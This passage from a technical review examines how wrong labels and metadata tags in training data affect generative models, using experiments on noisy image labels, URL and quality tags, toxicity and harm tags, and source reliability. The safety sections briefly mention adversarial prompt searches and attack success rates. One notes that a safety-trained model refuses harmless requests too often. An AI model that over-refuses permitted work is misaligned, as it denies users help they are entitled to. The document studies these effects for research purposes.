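Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, exposed classifiers and generators to the same noise. Their generators were diffusion models with 15.7 million parameters that produced images for a given class label. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Each time an image came up in training, its label had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random wrong one. Peng and Jin lengthened training as the noise increased, so that every model saw the same number of correct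 labels. They then had each generator produce images of randomly chosen classes and used a separate classifier to check whether the images matched those classes.

This setup tests the mixture law directly. The classes are equally common and the errors are evenly spread, so the contamination share under each label equals the error rate, η. The law therefore predicts that agreement falls to 1 − η times its value with perfect labels. The checking classifier sometimes mistakes another class for the requested one, but this adds at most 0.3 points. The table compares the predictions with the measured agreement and with the accuracy of classifiers that Peng and Jin trained on equally noisy labels.

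| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 generator, predicted | CIFAR-10 generator, measured | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 generator, predicted | CIFAR-100 generator, measured | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.1% | 95.3% | – | 65.2% | 79.0% |
| 9% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 95.1% | 59.3% | 54.3% | 77.3% |
| 23% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 90.2% | 50.2% | 38.9% | 67.7% |
| 33% | 62.7% | 57.9% | 89.2% | 43.5% | 30.4% | 63.7% |
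| 50% | 47.0% | 40.6% | 85.4% | 32.6% | 17.0% | 61.7% |

With half the labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 generator lost 53 points and the classifier lost 10. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images, the classifier's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, which Peng and Jin attribute to its longer training. When they held the amount of training fixed, accuracy fell to 71.1%. Classifiers trained on small subsets of ImageNet lost much more, so the amount of correct data matters here too.

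The quality of the generated images hardly changed, though they often showed the wrong thing. Peng and Jin measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. As label noise increased from zero to 50%, the distance rose from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. By analogy, text generated under a contaminated tag should remain fluent, so a developer who checks only its quality would miss the problem.

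Other generators also learn the errors. Thekumparampil, Khetan and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels*, studied generative adversarial networks, in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. They show that the standard method, given enough capacity, learns the corrupted distribution and so produces images from classes other than the one requested. Unlike Peng and Jin, they report that noise also made the images worse.

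### Why the generators did worse than the law predicts

The generators did worse than the law predicts in all eight comparisons. With 9% of the labels wrong, they behaved as the law would predict for about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 17% on CIFAR-100. With half the labels wrong, they behaved as it would predict for 57% on CIFAR-10 and 74% on CIFAR-100. Peng and Jin give one figure per noise level without error bars, but a shortfall that appears in every comparison and grows with the noise is unlikely to be chance. They don't compare their results with the mixture law, so the possible explanations are conjecture.

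The generators may have partly ignored the labels. A CIFAR-10 label gives 3.3 bits of information about an image's class when all the labels are correct, but only 0.7 bits when half are wrong. Training can gain at most that much per image from using the label, which is very little compared with the information in the image itself. A CIFAR-100 generator that ignored the label for half its images and otherwise followed the law would reach 17% agreement at the highest noise level, the same as the measured value. This shows that the explanation could work, but adjusting the proportion of ignored labels would fit almost any shortfall.

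The amount of data per class probably matters too. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Even with perfect labels, its generator matched the requested class only 65% of the time, while the classifier recognized 79% of real photographs. On CIFAR-10 the two figures were almost equal. So the generator that learned its labels less well also fell further below the prediction. If the same holds for text, the law should be more accurate for common tags than for rare ones, and it will underestimate the damage to rare ones.

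A small model may also blend classes. The ideal generator produces either a cat or a dog, but a small one may produce something in between, which the checking classifier can assign to any class. The overall quality score wouldn't necessarily reveal the blending.

Peng and Jin drew new wrong labels on every pass, so the same photograph appeared under many labels during training, whereas a mislabeled document in a corpus keeps the same wrong tag. It is unknown whether redrawing the labels moved their results toward the law or away from it.

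### Errors that all point the same way

Classifiers lose their advantage when the errors are consistent. Peng and Jin gave every mislabeled image the label of the class after its true one on the list. With a third of the labels wrong, the CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 88.0%, close to its result with random errors. With half wrong, it fell to 40.7%, compared with 85.4% for random errors.

At 50%, the right label and the one wrong label are equally frequent, so the classifier can only guess between them. Rolnick and colleagues found the same boundary in networks trained with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Their accuracy stayed high even when the noise favored particular wrong classes, as long as the right label was still slightly more frequent than any other.

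Peng and Jin explain the difference through gradients, the directions in which single examples push the model's parameters. In a language model at the start of training, they found that gradients from correct examples pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.52, while gradients from random errors were nearly unrelated, at 0.001. Averaging over a batch therefore mostly canceled the random errors, though it would not cancel errors that all push in the same direction.

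Tagging errors are usually consistent. Most documents misfiled under a human-author tag are AI-written and share many features. Even a classifier guessing the tag from the text would tolerate at most 50% label noise here, not 90% or 99.9%.

### Why tolerance of wrong tokens says little about wrong tags

Peng and Jin also conclude that language models are highly resistant to bad data. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about nine billion tokens of web text, replacing up to half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones but leaving the preceding text clean. With half the targets random, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats per token, which they call a modest increase.

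The mixture law predicts almost exactly this rise. If half the targets are random, the best possible model gives half its probability to random tokens, spread over a vocabulary of 50,257, and the other half to real text. Nearly every real token then has half its former probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The measured rise was 0.72. In a second set of runs, Peng and Jin kept the amount of training fixed, so the noisier models saw less clean text. Those results also stay close to the law:

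| Random target tokens | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.10 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 23% | 0.26 nats | 0.30 nats |
| 33% | 0.41 nats | 0.48 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.79 nats |

GPT-2 therefore learned the errors roughly in proportion to their frequency. Peng and Jin report no samples from the model, but about half the tokens it generated should be random. Language models seem more robust than image generators partly because the two are measured on different scales. Halving a probability adds 0.69 to a loss of 2.87, while halving an image generator's agreement lowers it by 47 percentage points. Peng and Jin acknowledge that no common measure exists for text, images and classification.

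A wrong tag also differs from the errors in the GPT-2 experiment, where the model read clean text and had to predict corrupted tokens. A wrong tag leaves the text intact but gives the model a false condition. Peng and Jin argue that models are robust when a rich input precedes a simple target, such as a long text before one token, and fragile when a poor input precedes a complex target, such as a class label before an image. By that reasoning, a tag before a document resembles the class label, most closely at the start of the text, where the model has only the tag to go on. Later, the model can also infer the kind of document from the text it has already read.

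The loss is therefore a poor way to detect wrong tags. Under the mixture law, the total loss on a correctly tagged document rises by at most −ln(1 − η). If half the documents under a tag are misfiled, the limit is 0.69 nats, or 0.0007 nats per token in a thousand-token document. That is about a thousandth of the rise with corrupted tokens, yet half the texts the model writes under the tag would be of the wrong kind.

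Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, came closer to this situation by adding whole sequences of gibberish to GPT-2's training text. With 5% gibberish, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and with 20% by about 1%. They explain this by assuming that gibberish and real text never share an opening, so a few words of real text are enough to rule out gibberish. Under the mixture law, a model trained on 20% gibberish would still produce it 20% of the time without a prompt. Misfiled articles can open the same way as articles that belong under the tag, so ruling them out takes a longer prompt.

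Another of Peng and Jin's experiments is more like AI text under a human tag, and the law fails badly in it. They trained small models to translate sentences or summarize news, and replaced some of the human-written target texts with the output of a half-trained model. Under the law, an error rate of 9% should raise the loss by at most 0.10 nats per text. The measured loss rose by 0.21 nats per token for translation and 0.14 for summaries. At 50%, the rises were 0.80 and 0.61 nats per token. The replacements also removed correct examples from a fairly small dataset, but losing 9% of them seems too little to explain such a rise. The models may have learned patterns from the machine-written texts that also affected their predictions of human ones. In Krestnikov's experiments, by contrast, the models gave one consistent false rule a probability close to its share of the training data. If tagged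 pretraining behaves more like the translation experiment, fluent mislabeled text will do more damage than its share suggests.

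## What have experiments with URL, source and control-code tags shown?

No published study appears to have pretrained language models on increasing shares of wrong tags and measured how the models respond to those tags. The closest evidence comes from experiments that replaced, removed or coarsened the tags, and from models trained on tags from imperfect classifiers. This evidence suggests that wrong tags would reduce a model's general skill only a little but could do much more harm to steering, the control a user gets by putting a tag before a prompt.

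Researchers usually measure a model's skill with benchmark questions and no tag in the prompt. To measure steering, they have to give the same model different tags and compare the results. Label noise can affect skill and steering very differently. When half the training labels were wrong, Peng and Jin's image generators still produced images of almost normal quality, but more than half of the images showed the wrong class.

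### Random strings in place of addresses

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. Putting the site's domain name before each document raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.7, as much as training an untagged model on 50% more text did. They then repeated the training with other kinds of tag.

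| Tag during training | Ten-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Random string in place of each domain name | 56.7 |
| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name for the top 0.2% of sites, otherwise "unknown" | 56.4 |
| Domain name for the top 2% of sites, otherwise "unknown" | 56.3 |
| Ending of the domain name only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
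| No tag | 55.7 |

The random strings may look like evidence that wrong tags do no harm, since "7dsjuj3a-olp0" isn't the address of any site. But each domain name always became the same string. Every Wikipedia page still shared a tag with all the other Wikipedia pages and with nothing else. If h is a one-to-one replacement of tags, then for every document x

p(x | h(c)) = p(x | c)

The model therefore has the same distributions to learn as before, and the replacement puts no documents in the wrong group. A test of wrong tags would have to move documents between groups, for example by giving a tenth of the pages the domain name of another page chosen at random.

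Random strings remove the resemblance between names, such as the word "quiz" that the addresses of two quiz sites may share. Losing this resemblance didn't change the average, although some individual benchmarks moved by about two points. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 75.7% to 73.7%, while accuracy on Social IQA, which covers social situations, rose from 52.6% to 54.8%.

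Differences this small are hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. They estimated that the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but they did this by repeating only the last 10% of the untagged run with different data. Complete runs may vary more.

### How much skill can wrong tags cost?

When only the top 0.2% of sites kept their names, the remaining 58% of the text was tagged "unknown", but the model still kept 0.7 points of the 1.0-point gain. When the top 2% of sites kept their names, only 35% of the text was tagged "unknown", yet the score was 0.1 points lower, probably by chance. Wrong tags should reduce the gain more than missing ones, because they also put documents that don't belong into otherwise clean groups, but nobody has measured how much more.

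The experiment with short topic labels comes closer to testing the effect of label error. Gao and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model read the beginning of each document and write a topic such as "technology leader biography". Across a whole corpus, some of these labels must be wrong, but the model trained on them scored only 0.1 points lower than the one trained on domain names.

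If every tag were chosen at random, tags and texts would be independent, so p(x | c) = p(x). An ideal model would then ignore the tag and learn what an untagged model learns. As a rough upper limit, wrong tags could therefore erase only the improvement from correct tags, which is one point in these experiments.

Two controls support the assumption that useless tokens do little harm. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on nine benchmarks. The average score was 46.7 both with and without two empty markers in front of each sequence. In *Beyond URLs*, which uses the same setup, adding five meaningless tokens raised the average to 47.1. But in both controls, every document got the same tokens. Random tags would differ between documents, and a real model might use some capacity to learn that the differences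 mean nothing.

The gain from correct tags also varies between laboratories. Fan and colleagues scored 46.7 with the two-stage method of tagged training and cooldown, no better than without tags. When they instead left the tag off a random 10% of the text, they scored 47.8, and the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the untagged model's result after 100 billion. Gao and colleagues had found the opposite order, with 56.7 for the two-stage method and 56.4 for mixing tagged and untagged text throughout. Fan and colleagues suggest that differences in datasets, models or evaluation software might explain why they couldn't reproduce the earlier gain. If a gain of a whole point can appear in one laboratory and not in another, the effect of 5% wrong tags on skill would be very hard to detect.

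Tags can also improve skill when they come after the text. In *Beyond URLs*, some models learned to predict a tag placed after the document, which raised the average to 47.1 with coarse quality scores and to 47.3 with detailed topic and format labels. A wrong tag in this position is a wrong label in a classification task, and classifiers tolerate random label errors well. The gain might therefore survive a higher error rate than with tags at the start, though this is conjecture. A user can't steer the text with such a tag, because the model produces it only after the text is finished.

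### Quality scores and addresses together

Fan and colleagues also tested tags from classifiers, both alone and together with web addresses. One tag gave a document's educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The corpus contained only documents that scored at least 3 after rounding, so the tag had only three values. Another tag combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". All the scores below come from prompts without tags.

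| Tag during training | Average with no examples in the prompt | Average with five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Web address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |

The quality score didn't help when used alone, and adding it to the address eliminated the address's gain. A comparison in *Beyond URLs* makes wrong labels an unlikely explanation for the first result. A classifier gives each document a decimal score. The coarse tag rounds this score to a whole number, while the fine tag keeps the first decimal place and has values from 25 to 50. An error in the decimal score can affect both tags, but it changes the fine tag more often, because an error of 0.2 points always changes the tenths but pushes only about one score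 in five across a rounding boundary. Yet the fine tag raised the five-example average to 47.3, while the coarse tag left it at 46.6.

A classifier's errors also differ from random ones because it gives the same text the same score every time. Even a score that a human would reject therefore groups documents by something they have in common. Gao and colleagues' experiment with random strings suggests that consistent groups are enough to improve skill, whatever their names. Random tagging errors would make the groups less consistent, so the results with quality scores and random strings don't show how much random errors would reduce skill.

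*Beyond URLs* attributes the better result to the finer scale, whose 26 values can carry up to 4.7 bits of information about a document, compared with 1.6 bits for three values. Fineness can't be the whole explanation, because the topic and format tags have 576 combinations, or up to 9.2 bits, and produced no gain. The five meaningless tokens carry no information, yet they produced a gain of 0.4 points. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers report averages over three runs only for the methods that beat the untagged model.

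Fineness doesn't explain the loss from combining tags either. When Fan and colleagues added the fine score to the address, the model learned faster at first but finished about level with the untagged model, even though each tag had helped on its own. They suspect that the tags conflict because the groups the model infers from addresses don't match the groups defined by the scores. An ideal model would ignore a tag that added nothing, so any such conflict must come from the way real models learn.

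Another possibility is that the model comes to depend on the tag, which benchmark questions lack. Higuchi and colleagues' grammar experiments, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, point to a weakness of this kind with short prompts. The quality-score model fits this pattern, trailing the untagged model by 0.9 points with no examples in the prompt but by only 0.1 with five. Most of its remaining weakness was on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, where it scored 41.0% against the untagged model's 45.1%. Its score rose to 44.3% when Fan and colleagues put "Quality Score: 5" before the questions. The model had evidently learned most of what it needed but used it less well without the tag.

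If the same is true of the combined tags, supplying both in the prompt should recover much of the loss. The model with combined tags ended 0.6 points below the untagged one. This matters for wrong tags because real models can evidently lose more skill than correct tags would have added, so they aren't guaranteed to stay within the limit derived for an ideal model.

### Steering with real and invented addresses

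Gao and colleagues tested steering by asking one model the same questions with either of two web addresses in front of them. One address belonged to 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
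| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The model scored 7.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA with the trivia site's address than with the message board's, and 5.1 points higher on average across the four benchmarks, whereas tagged training had raised general skill by one point. The last 10% of training was a cooldown without tags, so the model's associations with particular addresses had survived it. Associations learned from mislabeled documents would probably survive it too.

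A multiple-choice test, like a classifier, counts only the most probable answer, so benchmark accuracy may not reflect damage that would show in freely written text. If accuracy instead behaved like an average over sampled texts, wrong tags would shrink the 7.3-point gap in proportion. The mixture law would then predict a gap of 5.8 points if 10% of the documents under each address actually belonged to the other.

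An address can have an effect even if the site doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA, without trying alternatives. These addresses raised the tagged model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2, but raised the untagged model's by only 0.1. The made-up sites had no pages in the training data, so the model must have generalized from addresses with similar parts, such as "fact" or "quiz".

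The simplest form of the mixture law treats the documents under each tag separately, so it doesn't cover influence between similar addresses. If such influence exists, misfiled documents on a few quiz sites could affect prompts that name other quiz sites, and correctly tagged documents on those other sites could reduce the damage. Both effects are conjecture. Using random strings as tags would prevent both by making the names unrelated, so a developer could compare readable addresses with random strings at the same error rate to see how far the damage spreads through names.

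Full web addresses make this kind of generalization necessary. Nearly every page has its own address, so a tag usually covers one document, and its contamination share is either zero or 100%. A user who supplies only a domain name relies on what all of that site's pages have in common, so the useful contamination share is the share of misfiled pages across that domain.

The page-specific part of an address can also help predict the words that follow. In *Beyond URLs*, training loss fell almost as fast for a model trained with only this part as for one trained with the full address, apparently because the model could copy words from the tag. Its benchmark average was 46.9, compared with 47.2 for domain names and 47.7 for full addresses. If an article about tax law is tagged with the name of a cooking page, the mismatch is clear almost at once, whereas the wrong newspaper's name may fit the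 text well. Errors in domain names could therefore be harder for a model to detect than errors in page names.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, topic and format tags steered the output even though they didn't improve skill. When a model was given a tag for a fashion blog and asked why Julius Caesar was assassinated, it soon started writing about Roman clothing. Guidance, which exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the tag, had stronger effects, and at one setting the model attributed the assassination to Caesar's "taste in makeup".

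Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate continuations of 50 health prompts and 50 history prompts from 1 to 10. The health texts averaged 8.01 without a tag, 8.26 with a suitable topic and format tag, and 9.07 with guidance as well. The history averages were 5.35, 5.23 and 7.15, so the tag alone made little difference. The topic labels came from classifiers, which suggests that tags can steer a model despite some errors. But the ratings covered coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance, and did not measure how many texts were of the wrong kind, which is what the mixture law predicts.

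Suppose that a tenth of the articles tagged as Australian in Mukherjee and colleagues' news corpus are really American, and that both kinds are equally likely to discuss the school year. The mixture law then predicts that, under the Australian tag, about one in ten sampled answers on when school starts will follow the American calendar. A general benchmark without country tags might show no change, so a developer should measure how often the model gives answers from the wrong country separately from its skill.

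### Harm that remains under a "good" tag

Experiments with tags for harmful text give the closest evidence on steering with imperfect labels. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They split each document into sentences and scored every sentence with Detoxify, a toxic-comment classifier. For training, they put a "good" mark before each sentence whose toxicity score was low enough to pass a chosen threshold, and a "bad" mark before the others.

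The researchers then had the model write 4,096 short texts after the "good" mark and scored these with Detoxify too. The average toxicity score was 0.0011, about 13 times lower than the 0.0141 for a model trained without marks. This is a large effect for a tag that depends on an automatic classifier, but the scores don't measure how much toxic text remained, because Detoxify both assigned the marks and graded the results. If Detoxify misses a certain kind of insult, text containing it gets a "good" mark in training, the model learns to write such insults under that mark, and Detoxify misses them again in the test.

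If 1% of all sentences are toxic and the classifier misses a fifth of them, about 0.2% of the sentences marked "good" are toxic. Under the mixture law, the mark can then reduce toxic sentences by a factor of about five at most, even if the classifier's own scores fall by a factor of 13. In general, the true reduction can't exceed one divided by the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses, so a classifier that misses 10% allows at most a tenfold reduction.

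Wrong marks may not account for all of the remaining toxicity score. Korbak and colleagues report that the score kept falling throughout training, with no clear sign of leveling off. The mixture law predicts a constant level only after the model has fully learned what the mark means, so this model probably had not fully learned it. The model also learns to imitate sentences just on the good side of the threshold, which have scores above zero.

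The sampling method may have made the results look better. Korbak and colleagues sampled text at a temperature of 0.7, which favors probable tokens, and excluded the least probable ones. Gao and colleagues used the same settings when they found that including Wikipedia's URL made generated text several times less toxic than including no URL. These settings tend to make rare kinds of text rarer, so more of the mislabeled text could appear if the model's probabilities were left unchanged.

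Korbak and colleagues also searched for prompts that would make their models write toxic text, in repeated rounds that built on the most successful prompts. Training with marks still reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. According to the prompt-weight formula, such a search should favor prompts much more typical of toxic text than of harmless text. The search could therefore uncover missed toxic sentences that ordinary sampling rarely brings out, but only if a different classifier or a person grades the replies.

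The method also worked for personal information and for Python code that breaks a standard style guide. The code labels came from a program that checks the style rules, so they should contain far fewer errors than toxicity labels. But for code, removing badly scored files from the training data worked better than marking them. Wrong labels are probably not the only reason that undesirable text remains under a "good" mark.

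In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged only the potentially harmful passages, so the model learns to treat a harmful passage without a tag as ordinary text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and sampled from it with a method that steers away from continuations that make the harm tag likely.

To get labels, Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate a sample of web pages for safety on a scale from 0 to 5. They then scored the full corpus with two classifiers: a language model given the same rating instructions and a smaller model trained on 10,000 rated examples. They gave each passage the higher of the two risk scores to miss as little harmful text as possible.

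Taking the higher score makes untagged text safer but tags more harmless passages as harmful. Suppose that 2% of passages are harmful, that each classifier misses 20% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and that the classifiers' errors are independent.

| Labeling method | Harmful share of untagged passages | Harmless share of tagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.43% | 75% |
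| Higher score of two classifiers | 0.09% | 83% |

This trade-off is sensible for a model that should produce safe text, but the many false alarms could make it avoid harmless subjects that resemble harmful ones. Maini and colleagues report a modest loss of helpfulness because their model refuses too often, though the main cause may be that they also trained it on dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests.

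Their complete method cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop can't be attributed to the tag alone, because the method also includes filtering, 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, refusal dialogues and educational texts about ethics. The researchers also found that pretraining is a better time to teach such a tag than fine-tuning, because an association learned in fine-tuning fails after further training on harmless data.

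The calculation above is also optimistic because it assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors. One used GPT-4o-mini's rating instructions and the other learned from its ratings, so they are likely to miss some of the same passages. If both missed exactly the same ones, the second classifier would add no protection, and 0.4% of the untagged passages would still be harmful.

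## Does a model learn how far to trust a tag?

"Trust" here means only how strongly a model's output depends on a tag. A tag may indicate one kind of document and the text after it another. Under the mixture law, the more accurately a tag was applied in training, the more contrary text it takes to outweigh it. A model trained with noisy tags should therefore rely more on the text.

Experiments show that models can learn such differences between tags. Most of these experiments used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training after pretraining, on small artificial datasets.

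### Reliable and unreliable definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model learns more from a new statement if earlier statements with the same tag were true. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias. The tags were random six-character strings, so the model couldn't have learned from pretraining which one to rely on.

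In the first stage, the model trained on tagged definitions of aliases and, as separate examples, on questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while definitions with the other never did. For example, an alias defined as Socrates might have answers that were false of Socrates. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases for new people, with the same two tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model questions about the new aliases. Since the second stage included no answers, any difference in the model's responses between the two tags had to come from what it had learned about the tags in the first stage.

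Across 20 runs with different random seeds, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases defined under the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it was larger for direct questions such as "What is the name of xyz?". The training loss was nearly the same for both kinds of definition, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the effect.

In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags imperfect. A share α of the definitions under the reliable tag were true, and the same share of those under the unreliable tag were false, so each tag had a contamination share of 1 − α. The higher α was, the more the model favored definitions with the reliable tag. At α = 0.5, where the tags carry no information, the model treated both tags alike, and whether it absorbed a definition depended only on whether the definition agreed with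 the answers.

At α = 0.95, the model absorbed false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones. So a 5% error rate did not stop the model from relying on the tag, and that reliance led it to absorb the errors despite contrary evidence.

The mixture law doesn't predict how large these differences should be, because the questions had no tag. The results show that tags in pretraining can also affect how a model answers untagged questions.

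### How reliance changes with accuracy

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, report figures for several levels of source reliability. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two made-up news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions without a source, which agreed with one of the two. For the other 20, the model had to choose between the sources by how often each had been right about the first 40.

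| How often TechNews was right in training | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

A model that followed the sources in proportion to their accuracy would have matched TechNews 90% of the time in the second row and 75% in the third. The measured figures are higher, as expected if the model gives its most probable answer. The 60% in the last row may reflect a slight initial bias toward TechNews, perhaps because its name suits the subject. Using random strings as source names avoids this problem.

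The model only had to recall the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, but their early results were inconclusive.

### What remains unexplained

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why. If the first stage had only taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done equally well with the other two. When the researchers combined the stages, the model did better with the reliable tag, so the order of training seems to matter. Pretraining usually mixes all sources from the start, which is closer to the combined version.

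Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect a false definition only if it has learned the relevant facts. A much smaller model, trained from scratch on a simple task with numbers, also showed it weakly, so the effect doesn't require a large pretrained model.

Larger batches, meaning more examples per training step, weakened the effect. It practically disappeared when one batch held nearly the whole dataset, but overall accuracy also fell, so the cause is unclear. Pretraining batches are large in absolute terms but contain only a tiny part of the corpus, and the experiment doesn't show whether a batch's absolute size or its share of the dataset matters.

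Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations while it answered questions about an alias. The classifiers couldn't identify which tag the alias's definition had carried, so the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The tag more likely affects how the model stores the definition during training. The gradients support this because, after the first stage, the training updates for a new definition and for questions about it pointed in more similar directions if the definition had the reliable tag.

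If pretraining works the same way, a false statement under a trusted tag harms the model when the model trains on it. Later evidence that the tag is unreliable might then reduce what the model learns from new documents without undoing what it learned from old ones. This is conjecture, and the classifiers did succeed when the alias came before the tag. But in metadata-conditioned pretraining the tag comes first, as it did in the main experiment.

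### Tags that mark facts worth storing

A model can also learn to give more of its limited capacity to documents with a certain tag. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge the models stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text covered a limited set of people, and each fact about them appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk" biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared.

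Adding junk to the training data cut the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful biography, capacity fell by only a factor of 2. With the token and 300 exposures per fact, the models stored as much as they had from 100 exposures without junk. The models learned from the text alone, with no explanation of the token, that the facts after it were repeated.

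The token was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show how many labeling errors it would take to remove this benefit. Junk was seven times as common as useful text, so mislabeling even a small fraction of it would considerably contaminate the text under the token. If 1% of the junk received the token, about 6.5% of the text under it would be junk. If 10% did, the share would be 41%.

Another conjecture is that the harm from missing tokens depends on where they are missing. If a random tenth of the useful biographies lost the token, each person would still have about 90 marked exposures out of 100. If the same number of errors removed the token from every biography of one person in ten, the model would have to learn those people's facts as it learns junk. A publisher whose whole site has the wrong tag is like the second case.

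Allen-Zhu and Li's token marked facts that recur, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags marked statements that agree with other data. Allen-Zhu and Li generated all their facts at random, so their token did not distinguish true facts from false ones. A model that learns to store what follows a tag would presumably store a frequently repeated falsehood just as well as a truth.

### What happens without the tag

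A model that relies on tags may get less practice at recognizing a document's type from its text. Higuchi and colleagues found a severe case of this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated sequences from artificial grammars with five levels of rules and two alternatives at each level, for 32 possible grammars. A full set of five tags identified the alternative used at each level. They masked the tags in half of the training sequences.

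The researchers then gave the models the beginning of a sequence without tags and checked whether the completed sequence was grammatical.

| Tags during training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One level | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three levels | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five levels | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

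With a prompt of five tokens, models trained on full tags never produced a grammatical sequence, while those trained without tags did so 81% of the time. With 25 tokens, the gap nearly disappeared. Training with tags for only one level did almost no harm with short prompts, so the weakness seems to depend on how much of the information the model needs comes from the tags.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this by dividing prediction into two steps. Without a tag in the prompt, a model has to infer the grammar and then continue the sequence under it. Training with tags makes the second step easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the first. The models' activations fit this account. For models trained with three or five levels of tags, a classifier given the activations after five tokens identified the grammar at about chance accuracy. After 50 to 100 tokens, it did almost as well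 as it did for models trained without tags.

Two details make the zero score less striking. The average loss on untagged sequences was almost the same for all models, even at the fifth token, so the weakness appeared only when a model had to complete a sequence. There may also be only a few distinct five-token prompts. With one-token prompts, the models trained on one level of tags averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40 points, exactly what one perfect run and four complete failures would produce. If each model gave nearly the same continuation to every short prompt, a single repeated mistake could reduce its score to zero.

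Higuchi and colleagues didn't test wrong tags. In principle, errors would give a model a reason to check each tag against the text, and so more practice at recognizing the grammar, but a few errors would provide only a weak incentive. Identifying the grammar of an untagged sequence can reduce a model's loss by at most ln 32, or about 3.5 nats. Half of the sequences had no tags, so the possible reduction averaged up to 1.7 nats per sequence, and the weakness still appeared. If 1% of the tagged sequences carried the tags of another grammar chosen at random, spotting the errors could reduce the loss by at most 0.09 nats per tagged sequence, so such a small error rate probably wouldn't remove the weakness.

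### A channel that the model has to use

Castillo and colleagues wanted their model to rely more on the features it receives through a separate channel, which the text can't alter. They cut documents into segments and shuffled the continuations at 15% of the boundaries. After such a splice, the earlier text predicts the next segment poorly, but the features still describe that segment correctly. Splicing therefore makes the features more useful, because they add more information about the next segment beyond what the earlier text provides.

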